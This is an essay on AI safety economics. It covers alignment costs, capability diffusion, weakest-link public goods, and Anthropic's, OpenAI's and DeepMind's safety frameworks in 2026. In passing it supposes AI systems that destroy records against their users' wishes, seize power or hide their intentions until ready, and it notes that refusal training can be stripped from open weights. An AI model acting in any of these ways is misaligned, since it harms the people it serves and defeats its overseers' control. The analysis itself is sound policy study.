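# Does one AI developer's safety spending matter if others offer similar capability without the safeguards?

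## Safety costs, diffusion and the weakest link

Companies that build advanced AI systems spend money and time on preventing harm, and their safeguards can make their products less useful. Their rivals may do less. Rivals also tend to reach the same abilities within months, and some publish their models for anyone to download, so a careful developer may protect its own model while a comparable one circulates with few safeguards. Economists have studied similar problems for decades as public goods problems. Three announcements in 2026 made this problem concrete for AI.

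### Mythos, Fable and GLM-5.3

On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because it was too good at breaking into software. In testing, the model found bugs in every major operating system and web browser, and it reproduced vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on them at the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic gave access to just over 40 organizations, which would use the model to find flaws in their own code and in open-source software. General release would wait for safeguards against harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Logan Graham, who ran Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to release similarly powerful models in six to 18 months.

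Fable 5, the version with safeguards, came out on June 9. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos but sends certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Then on August 14 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find security flaws. Z.ai planned to publish its parameters. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5. Z.ai delayed publication by two weeks for safety work, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that it built the model to refuse malicious requests. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used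 the model once the parameters were public.

GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at building attacks, as opposed to finding flaws. It scored 54.4% on the ExploitBench test against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 tasks against 247 in a six-hour trial on another test. In October Epoch AI, which published *Open-weight models*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Still, even before GLM-5.3 appeared, the gap was small enough to cast doubt on the point of withholding Mythos, as Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

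### What safety costs

The safety cost of a system is what its developer gives up to make it safe, compared with building the same system without that care. Most of the literature calls this the alignment tax, where alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. The word "tax" is slightly misleading, as the wiki of the forum LessWrong points out, because the cost includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. Real cases presumably lie between two extremes. If the cost is zero, nobody has a reason to release the unsafe version. If making the system safe destroys all its usefulness, the only choice is between an unsafe system and none.

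Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, split the cost of alignment into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the start of 2023.

- **Performance.** The safer model does worse at something customers want. Leike suggested measuring this in computing power: if the safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one in order to match the unaligned model's score, the cost is 100%.
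- **Development.** Researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback all go into making the model safe. Leike's rough guess was that this work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, came to between 5% and 20% of what the underlying model, GPT-3, had cost to develop.
- **Time to deployment.** A trained model sits unreleased while its developer makes it fit for release. For GPT-3 that took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do it in three.

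Fable 5 incurred all three kinds of cost in Leike's scheme. Nine weeks passed between the preview and the public version. Anthropic ran its own safety evaluations and had both staff and outsiders attack the model. Because Anthropic set the filters conservatively at launch, they also sent some legitimate scientific and security work to the weaker model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to the organizations testing Mythos Preview, but these do not clearly fit Leike's scheme because the money went into other people's defenses. Other companies have taken on safety costs too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

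Safety work can also make a model more attractive to customers. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size, and human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That result comes from training a model to be helpful, though, and restrictions on use may have the opposite effect. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter limits than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted than either, although Leike grants that the products differed in other ways too. Leike thought that even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive where customers can switch easily.

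EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarizes an April 2020 talk in which Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguished two ways to deal with such a cost. One is to pay it, by persuading individual developers to bear it or helping groups of them bear it together. The other is to reduce it, through research that makes the safe version of a system cheaper to build. The difference matters when developers have rivals, because paying makes a developer's own model safer, while a cheaper method, if its inventor shares it, lowers the cost for every later developer.

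### How a capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that first had it to others, and it has four channels.

- **Independent work.** Another developer reaches the same ability through its own research, as OpenAI was doing in April 2026, when Axios reported that it was finalizing a model similar to Mythos.
- **Published weights.** A developer puts a model's parameters online, and everyone with the hardware to run it has the capability.
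- **Distillation.** A follower trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is what researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected of GLM-5.3's predecessor, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).
- **Theft.** An intruder or an insider copies the parameters from the developer's machines, and so gets the model without the filters and monitoring that ran around it.

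The second channel, open-weight models, has changed the debate most. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through an interface the developer controls. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the advantages of open weights: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw, and some safety research needs access to the weights.

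The same openness takes away most of a developer's safeguards. Monitoring, filters and account bans depend on controlling access, so a developer cannot enforce them on copies running elsewhere, and it cannot take back the weights once they are published. A model's training to refuse some requests is part of the weights, but people who have the weights can often remove it. CAISI, the American government's testing center, said that users who run GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists manipulative prompts.

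### Three ways of adding up protection

A public good is available to everyone, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) treats AI safety as a public good. In one sense it clearly is, since a safeguard that prevents an attack with an AI-built weapon benefits the people who would have been attacked, whether or not they paid for it. Calling it a public good doesn't explain how the separate efforts of several developers combine into the protection that everyone gets. The economist Jack Hirshleifer addressed the general version of that question in 1983.

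Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, which is called the summation case. If gᵢ is what party i contributes and G is the protection everyone enjoys, then G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ. Hirshleifer added two other cases. In the weakest-link case, everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution, G = min gᵢ. In the best-shot case, it equals the largest, G = max gᵢ.

In a well-known illustration of the weakest link, each inhabitant of a low-lying island called Anarchia builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. Once the sea tops the lowest dike, it floods the whole island, however tall the other dikes are. Vaccine research is closer to a "best shot" problem, in which everyone benefits if one laboratory succeeds, however little the others achieve.

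Suppose three AI developers have protection levels of 9, 6 and 1 on a common scale. The most careful is considering whether to pay for a tenth unit.

| Rule | Shared protection at 9, 6, 1 | After raising the 9 to 10 | After raising the 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Best shot | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The totals in different rows measure different things, so the useful comparisons are mainly within a row. Under summation, the careful developer's tenth unit of spending adds one unit of protection for everyone, the same as if the least careful developer had spent it. Under best shot, it also adds one unit, while money spent at the least careful developer adds nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, the tenth unit adds nothing, and neither did the eight units above the minimum that the careful developer had already spent.

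However, as Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, an islander can build a dike around their whole plot, including the inland side. That costs more than a sea wall alone, but it keeps the plot dry whatever the neighbors do. So the weakest-link rule holds strictly only where people cannot protect themselves separately. In AI, a bank or a hospital could similarly harden its own computers and depend less on the most careless developer.

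### Matching and free-riding

The rules also create different incentives. Under summation, each party is tempted to free-ride by contributing little and relying on the protection others provide. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models this for two parties who share a computer system. For each party, there is a level of total effort beyond which another unit is not worth supplying, and each unit the other supplies is one fewer to supply oneself. In equilibrium, the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort and the other supplies none, which is also the outcome under best shot.

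In a weakest-link problem, neither party can gain by free riding on the other. Suppose that each of two parties gains 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise, and that contributing costs 1. If both contribute, each is ahead by 1, and a party that then drops out falls to 0 because it loses the benefit. But if neither contributes, a party that starts alone loses 1, so contributing nothing is stable too.

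When developers can choose among many levels of safety effort, many outcomes in which they all choose the same level are stable. A developer that goes above the others' level wastes money, and one that goes below it reduces its own protection. Suppose three developers would go as high as 9, 8 and 7 if they could count on the others. Then a shared level of 7 is stable, but so is a shared level of 3 or 0. The difficulty is reaching the higher level together, which depends largely on what each developer expects of the others. Varian finds that when the parties choose in turn and can see each other's choices, they settle on the highest level all of them are willing to match.

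Experiments give some support to this hopeful half of the theory. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had subjects play all three games in sequence and found the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot, as predicted. The other half of the theory concerns the party that cares least. If a developer's level is 1 because it expects nothing better from the others, reassurance may raise it. But if the developer would never go above 1 anyway, because safety is too expensive for it or the harm falls elsewhere, the leader's example won't help, and only a change in its costs or incentives will. Christiano's second approach, making safety cheaper, addresses those costs. In Varian's model, when costs vary between parties, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable with each party that joins, because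 each new party might have very high costs.

Under the weakest-link rule, we would not expect three developers to keep their efforts at 9, 6 and 1, because the first could cut its effort to 1 without losing any protection. If it stays at 9, either it has other reasons, such as customer demand, legal concerns or ethics, or it does not believe that the rule describes its situation.

Pure cases of summation or weakest link are probably rare. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the original article, describes a range of intermediate cases in which shared protection is a weighted sum of the contributions, with weights assigned by rank from smallest to largest. Equal weights give summation, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives weakest link. If the three developers contribute 1, 6 and 9, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, their shared protection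 is 4.9. Raising the 9 to 10 adds 0.1, while raising the 1 to 2 adds a full unit.

Economists call this the weaker-link case, and Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give protecting networked computers from viruses as an example. Some free-riding returns in this case. In one of their two-party games, matched levels of effort remain stable, but so do outcomes in which one party does more than the other. In a second, where returns to effort diminish faster, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside randomized choices) have one party contributing and the other doing nothing.

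How much a single developer's safety spending achieves depends on which of these rules, or which mixture of them, describes AI, and informed people disagree about that. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025), a speaker from FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, said that for many risks people are only as safe as the least safe model, because those who mean harm will turn to the most vulnerable one. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a different danger, AI systems that try to seize power, and its view is closer to best shot, because if the closed models are aligned and about six months ahead, they have those months to warn people and prepare a defense.

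## The case that spending alone is wasted or harmful

Under the weakest-link rule, a careful developer's extra spending adds no protection. People who think AI comes close to that rule have drawn two conclusions. One, futility, is that the money achieves nothing, because the harm a developer prevents on its own model will happen through somebody else's. The other, displacement, is that the money does damage, because the careful developer falls behind and leaves the most advanced work to companies that care less. Anthropic has used both arguments, at different times, to explain the terms of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. People often treat the two as one argument, but they rest on different premises, and at the extreme they contradict each other.

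### Futility

Suppose someone wants help breaking into a company's network. A closed model refuses, and its developer bans the account. The person then downloads an open-weight model that is nearly as good, removes its refusals and carries on. The first developer has paid for refusal training, filters and staff to watch accounts, and has probably annoyed some honest customers, but the company is no better off.

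The argument holds fully only if the less guarded model is good enough for the job and the attacker can find and run it with little extra effort or expense. These conditions are matters of degree. An attacker who needs an ability that only the leading developer's model has must wait for another developer to catch up, and one with little skill or hardware may give up after the first refusal.

The argument also fits misuse better than misalignment. A person who wants to cause harm can switch to another model. But if a hospital's AI system deletes patient records against everyone's wishes, a safeguard in that system would have saved the records, regardless of what other developers were selling. Harm on the largest scale is an exception, because if any one company's system could seize power, careful work at other companies helps only if it also helps to stop that system.

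Even if its premises hold, the futility argument covers only one developer's choice, with everyone else's behavior held fixed. Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally capable models, and the chance of a major attack in a given year is 1% if both keep their safeguards. If either or both drop them, the chance rises to 5%, because attackers can use an unprotected model. Once B has dropped its safeguards, A can truthfully say that its own make no difference, and B can say the same if A has dropped its safeguards. Together they have raised the risk fivefold, but neither can lower it by restoring its safeguards alone. This is the bad stable outcome of the weakest-link game. The futility argument can therefore be right about what A's safeguards achieve today without giving A a reason to stop trying to change B's behavior.

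### Displacement

The displacement argument starts from competition between developers. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would "set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

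A developer that holds back a model for a year has to sell its older model against rivals' newer ones. It loses customers and can then afford less computing power. Its safety researchers end up studying older systems, which may fail in different ways from the newest ones. Governments and job candidates are also more interested in the leading companies. Rivals pick up the lost customers, so the world gets about as much advanced AI as before, but more of it comes from developers with weaker protections.

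This argument requires that the cost of safety is large enough to change the leading developer's position, that whoever takes its place is less careful, and that the good it does by staying at the front outweighs the risk its own models add. The argument would hold even if the leader's safeguards worked perfectly and no attacker switched models.

The first of these requirements depends heavily on which safety measure is at issue. Anthropic (2026), explaining its new policy, reported that it had managed to adopt its "ASL-3" protections alone and at reasonable cost. These are mainly filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, plus stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic activated them in May 2025 and has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so they hardly displaced it. It worries about later levels. RAND, a research organization, has a five-step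 scale of security for model weights and describes the top step, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". The displacement argument is therefore strong against an open-ended pause or a vast security program, and weak against filters. Its strength is somewhere in between against a short delay, such as the one of at least six weeks that Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

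Critics have mostly objected to the last requirement. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place" in a list of complaints, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* in October 2026. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place, or from a tie for first. He added that Anthropic induces other companies to race by racing itself, and that the standard it sets is "woefully inadequate". Amodei gives recruitment as his example of influence. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. This requires a company that good people want to join, which may not have to be the one with the best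 model.

Another difficulty is that any developer can make the argument for itself. If three companies each believe they are the careful one, each has a reason to keep up with the other two, and all three keep going at a pace none of them would have chosen.

### Whether either argument needs the other

The futility and displacement arguments can each hold without the other. A company with a very profitable business elsewhere could pay for safety indefinitely without losing its place, but the spending would be futile if attackers used another developer's model. Displacement could still happen where safeguards work. If a leader's model could do something dangerous that no other model could, its safeguards would prevent real harm now, but their cost would let a careless rival overtake it in two years.

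Taken to the extreme, the two arguments conflict. If nothing a careful developer does affects the outcome, the world loses nothing when that developer drops out. Displacement matters only if the developer's research, example or influence does some good. Someone who makes both arguments therefore has to claim that safeguards on the developer's own model achieve little while its other safety work achieves a good deal. This position is coherent and resembles Christiano's distinction between paying a safety cost and reducing it. But it supports moving money toward research that rivals can adopt, rather than spending less on safety overall.

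### A promise to pause and two exceptions

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its policy that September. It defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of protections that grow stricter as models become more capable, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a model but could not yet meet the level that model required. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

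In that version, Anthropic addressed rivals in two places. It measured the risk of its models against a baseline, the danger that would exist without advanced AI. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic thus directly rejected the futility argument, because a catastrophic risk from another company's model did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one.

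The other place was an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI would help to stop it. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as possible. The exception was for defense, not because Anthropic was losing customers or its safeguards had become pointless.

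Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the exception much broader, again in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The exception no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's stated reason was that the extra risk from its own systems "would be small". If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

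Within 13 months, Anthropic went from ruling out a comparison with rivals' models to relying on one. Its 2024 reasoning was that acting alone would be futile, not that Anthropic would fall behind.

### How small additions become a large total

The comparison in the 2024 footnote measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds given the other models already available. Measuring this is sensible for a single release, and OpenAI did so for its own open-weight model in 2025. But it causes problems when every developer does the same in turn.

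Suppose existing models create a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and developers agree that a new release is acceptable if it raises the current risk by no more than a fifth. Suppose also that each release raises it by the full fifth, perhaps because each model is slightly more capable or easier to obtain than the last.

| Releases so far | Total yearly risk | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
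| 0 | 1.00% | – |
| 1 | 1.20% | 0.20 points |
| 5 | 2.49% | 0.41 points |
| 10 | 6.19% | 1.03 points |

After ten releases the risk is six times what it was, although no single release raised it by more than a fifth. The tenth release alone adds more than the original risk, yet it passes the same test as the first because developers judge each release against a background that includes the earlier ones.

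If the developers had measured every release against the original 1%, much as Anthropic's 2023 footnote does, each release could have added only 0.2 points, and the total after ten would have been 3%. A fixed baseline slows the rise, but only a limit on the total would stop it, and no single company can enforce one.

The developer also judges its own marginal risk, and it has a stake in the answer. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, raise this point in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, their assessment of the 2026 policy. They argue that keeping the promise to pause alongside the 2024 exception would have given Anthropic a perverse incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it was not.

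Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets the company justify going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, but it adds requirements. When risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies on such a comparison, it must publish what it knows about the other developers' models and protections, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, as well as from the chief executive. Anthropic also commits to saying when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. These disclosures would help readers see risk building up as developers justify their decisions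 by comparison with one another, but the total could still keep rising.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

OpenAI included a similar exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own requirements in that area. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

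The last condition had no counterpart in Anthropic's 2024 footnote. It stops OpenAI from lowering its protections all the way to its rival's level, but it may let them fall almost that far. If three developers' protections stand at 9, 6 and 1, the first can drop to 2 and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk is also a marginal test, so each developer in a series could pass it, as in the table.

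Google DeepMind made its standard conditional from the start in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, whereas OpenAI had described a specific event that would release it from a standard. Google DeepMind said that some protections lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly. It presented these protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic moved in the same direction. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no one company could slow down without help from regulators.

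### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its main argument became displacement, the concern that careful developers would pause while careless ones pressed on. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely and changed the policy as a precaution.

Anthropic gave other reasons as well. It had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would produce clear evidence to show to governments and rivals, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more capable models had appeared by the time it ended. Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels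 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt protections that would defeat even well-resourced attackers, probably including security near the fourth level of RAND's scale. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

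Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if others do or if it has a clear lead. Existing protections stayed in place, and in principle either policy could lead to the same final level. But in a weakest-link game, the level the parties reach depends on what they expect of each other, and rivals base their expectations partly on a well-known developer's default. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many of them modeled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some might treat the change as permission to weaken their own.

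The angriest objections concerned trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He asked how far it had broken promises, and how far it had benefited from people who acted on them. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic could not back out of its commitments.

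Karnofsky is right about the text, at least from 2024 on, because the footnotes included a broad exception, though the 2023 exception was far narrower. However, Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. The loss of trust matters beyond Anthropic's reputation. If safety depends on developers matching each other, each has to believe the others' promises, and a developer that has withdrawn one promise is harder to believe the next time.

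Williams and Freund nevertheless ended up more favorable than they began. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, falling behind as a result; kept the promise and used the exception when the time came; or dropped the promise, explained why, and published more about its risks. They prefer the last option. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they still see a real loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. A report that admits to unacceptable risk and defends deployment anyway would not have the same effect. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, as Anthropic says, the company should push harder for regulation than it has. Karnofsky replies that sufficient regulation does not look likely.

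### Three promises that depend on rivals

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to delay. Two of its three scenarios involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. AI crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

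In the first scenario, Anthropic has built a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delays development and deployment as needed to make that argument. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the company isn't committed to falling behind. If competitors are four months behind, the commitment covers a delay of less than four months.

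The second scenario applies when competitors have strong safety measures. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will meet or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can. Under the theory of weakest-link games, developers should match each other in this way, but the commitment is fragile because it depends on all competitors meeting the condition. If three developers have protections at 9, 6 and 1, the developer at 1 releases the developer at 9 from its commitment, even though the one at 6 might have been willing to raise its protections.

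The third, "general upleveling", needs only one competitor and does not depend on a highly capable model. If a rival adopts a protection that reduces the main risks significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could do the same at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome this as a way for good practice to spread. However, it covers only cheap improvements, so it does not answer the displacement argument, which is about expensive ones.

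The appendix leaves out a close race in which at least one serious rival is careless, the situation that prompted the rewrite. Anthropic's company-wide plans, including ASL-3, still apply in such a race, but the company does not promise to delay. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, and since version 3.1 (April 2026) it has explicitly said it remains free to pause. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

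Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, was still the current policy in mid-November. The change logs since 3.0 list no changes to the three scenarios, but events have brought the first one closer. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected of future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

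If a highly capable model is imminent, the first half of the first scenario holds. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company was considering revising the policy again to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

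## The case that a cautious leader's spending still counts

For a while after a new capability appears, only one developer has it. During that time, an attacker who meets a refusal can't turn to a comparable model with weaker safeguards, contrary to what the futility argument assumes, so everyone's safety depends on how careful that developer is. In the example of three developers with protection levels of 9, 6 and 1, if the most careful one reaches a new capability first, the shared level for that capability is 9, and it falls to 1 only when the least careful one catches up. Some arguments for safety spending depend on this interval, while others depend on the leader staying ahead for good or on rivals copying what it does.

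### Who meets a danger first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of why new capabilities tend to appear at the biggest spenders and then spread. A developer spends an amount of money i on computing power for training. The money buys a number of operations, fₕ(i), which depends on the price of chips. Those operations produce a level of performance p, which depends on how efficient the training methods are:

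p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Cheaper chips and better methods have two effects. The access effect is that reaching a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training a program to sort the images in a standard test set with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance each year. This includes the largest budgets, so by the time smaller developers reach an ability, the biggest investor has usually reached a new one.

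Pilz and colleagues do not put numbers on their curves, but an example with invented numbers shows where the lag comes from. Suppose a dangerous ability would cost $4 billion to train today and the cost halves every year. A developer that spends $1 billion on each model gets the ability after two years, and one that spends $125 million gets it after five. The lag is three years because the larger budget is eight times the smaller, and the cost must halve three times to fall by a factor of eight. In general, if R is the ratio of the budgets and T is the time the cost takes to halve, the lag is T × log₂ R.

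The lag depends on the speed of progress as well as on money. If costs halved every three months instead of every year, an eightfold budget advantage would keep the leader nine months ahead instead of three years. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a budget about 4,000 times the follower's. Faster progress across the field therefore shortens how long a leader's caution protects everyone, even if no follower spends more.

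Real leaders may do better than this, because they have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret. They may also do much worse if they publish their weights or someone steals them, because followers then pay nothing for training.

A leader also has to notice the danger, and without rigorous testing it may find out what its model can do only after the public has it. Money spent on testing can therefore matter even if the filters built on the results later become pointless. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that what the dangers really are is "an empirical question", and that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems. Governments can use what the leader learns to prepare before others have the same ability. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread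 to malicious actors the "critical period". If nobody uses that time to prepare, the leader's safeguards do little more than postpone the harm by the length of the lag.

The rule that the biggest spenders reach a capability first also has an exception. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a pathogen. The leading developers of general-purpose models may have no control over that danger.

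### Defenses that outlast the lead

A filter on the leader's model stops protecting people once attackers can use another developer's model, but a fix for a flaw in widely used software keeps working whichever model they use. Defensive work like this is closer to the best-shot case, because one developer that finds a flaw and gets it fixed protects everyone who installs the fix.

Anthropic gives this as its reason for holding back Mythos. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin's complaints, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said the company already had models of that class in February. He thought waiting until June for a general release had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead, but said many companies had secured their systems as a result.

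Defenders need time to find a flaw, write a fix, and get users to install it. If followers are six months behind and hospitals take four months to install an update, the leader has two months to find and repair the flaws that matter to hospitals. If followers are only four months behind, the leader has no time to do this, so the benefit can disappear while followers are still months behind.

For some dangers, the attacker may also have the advantage no matter how long the lag is. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. Defenses outside AI might then work better, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or controlling laboratory equipment, and the leader would mainly contribute an early warning.

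Even where a stronger model would help, the leader may have little commercial reason to build defensive systems, so governments might have to pay for them. Some of these systems would need access to sensitive networks or private messages, which creates other risks. The leader's advantage is also smallest against the best-funded opponents, such as hostile states, although the leader may be able to run many more copies of its model than they can.

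All this assumes that the leader can trust its own model, because a system its developer cannot control is a poor choice for guarding a power grid.

### Containing weaker systems

If the leader has a trustworthy system, it might also protect people against untrustworthy ones. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes this argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expects closed models to provide six months of warning, and he thinks the balance between attack and defense would still favor people after that. One advantage is that someone who downloads a model can use it but cannot develop it into a stronger one without a great deal of computing power.

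Alexander has serious reservations. He writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the big companies do not have things under control either. He also worries more about people misusing open-weight models than about those models taking over, and he relies on governments to deal with the misuse. He expects them to panic and ban open-weight models after criminals use the models to do billions of dollars of damage.

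He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI should make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably prompt a crackdown before a huge one became possible. But he concedes that attempts are rare and AI is improving quickly, so there may be no small attack before a huge one becomes possible.

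Alexander doesn't think people can wait for a warning of this sort when the danger is a superintelligent AI, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to act. This limits the value of a six-month lead, since a leader who can tell people what systems of a given strength will be able to do may still not know which of them will try to cause harm.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed a similar strategy, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Being Against Handoverism*. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their advantage to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak does not think people are on course to do this. Mowshowitz adds that even Barak's better path would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one.

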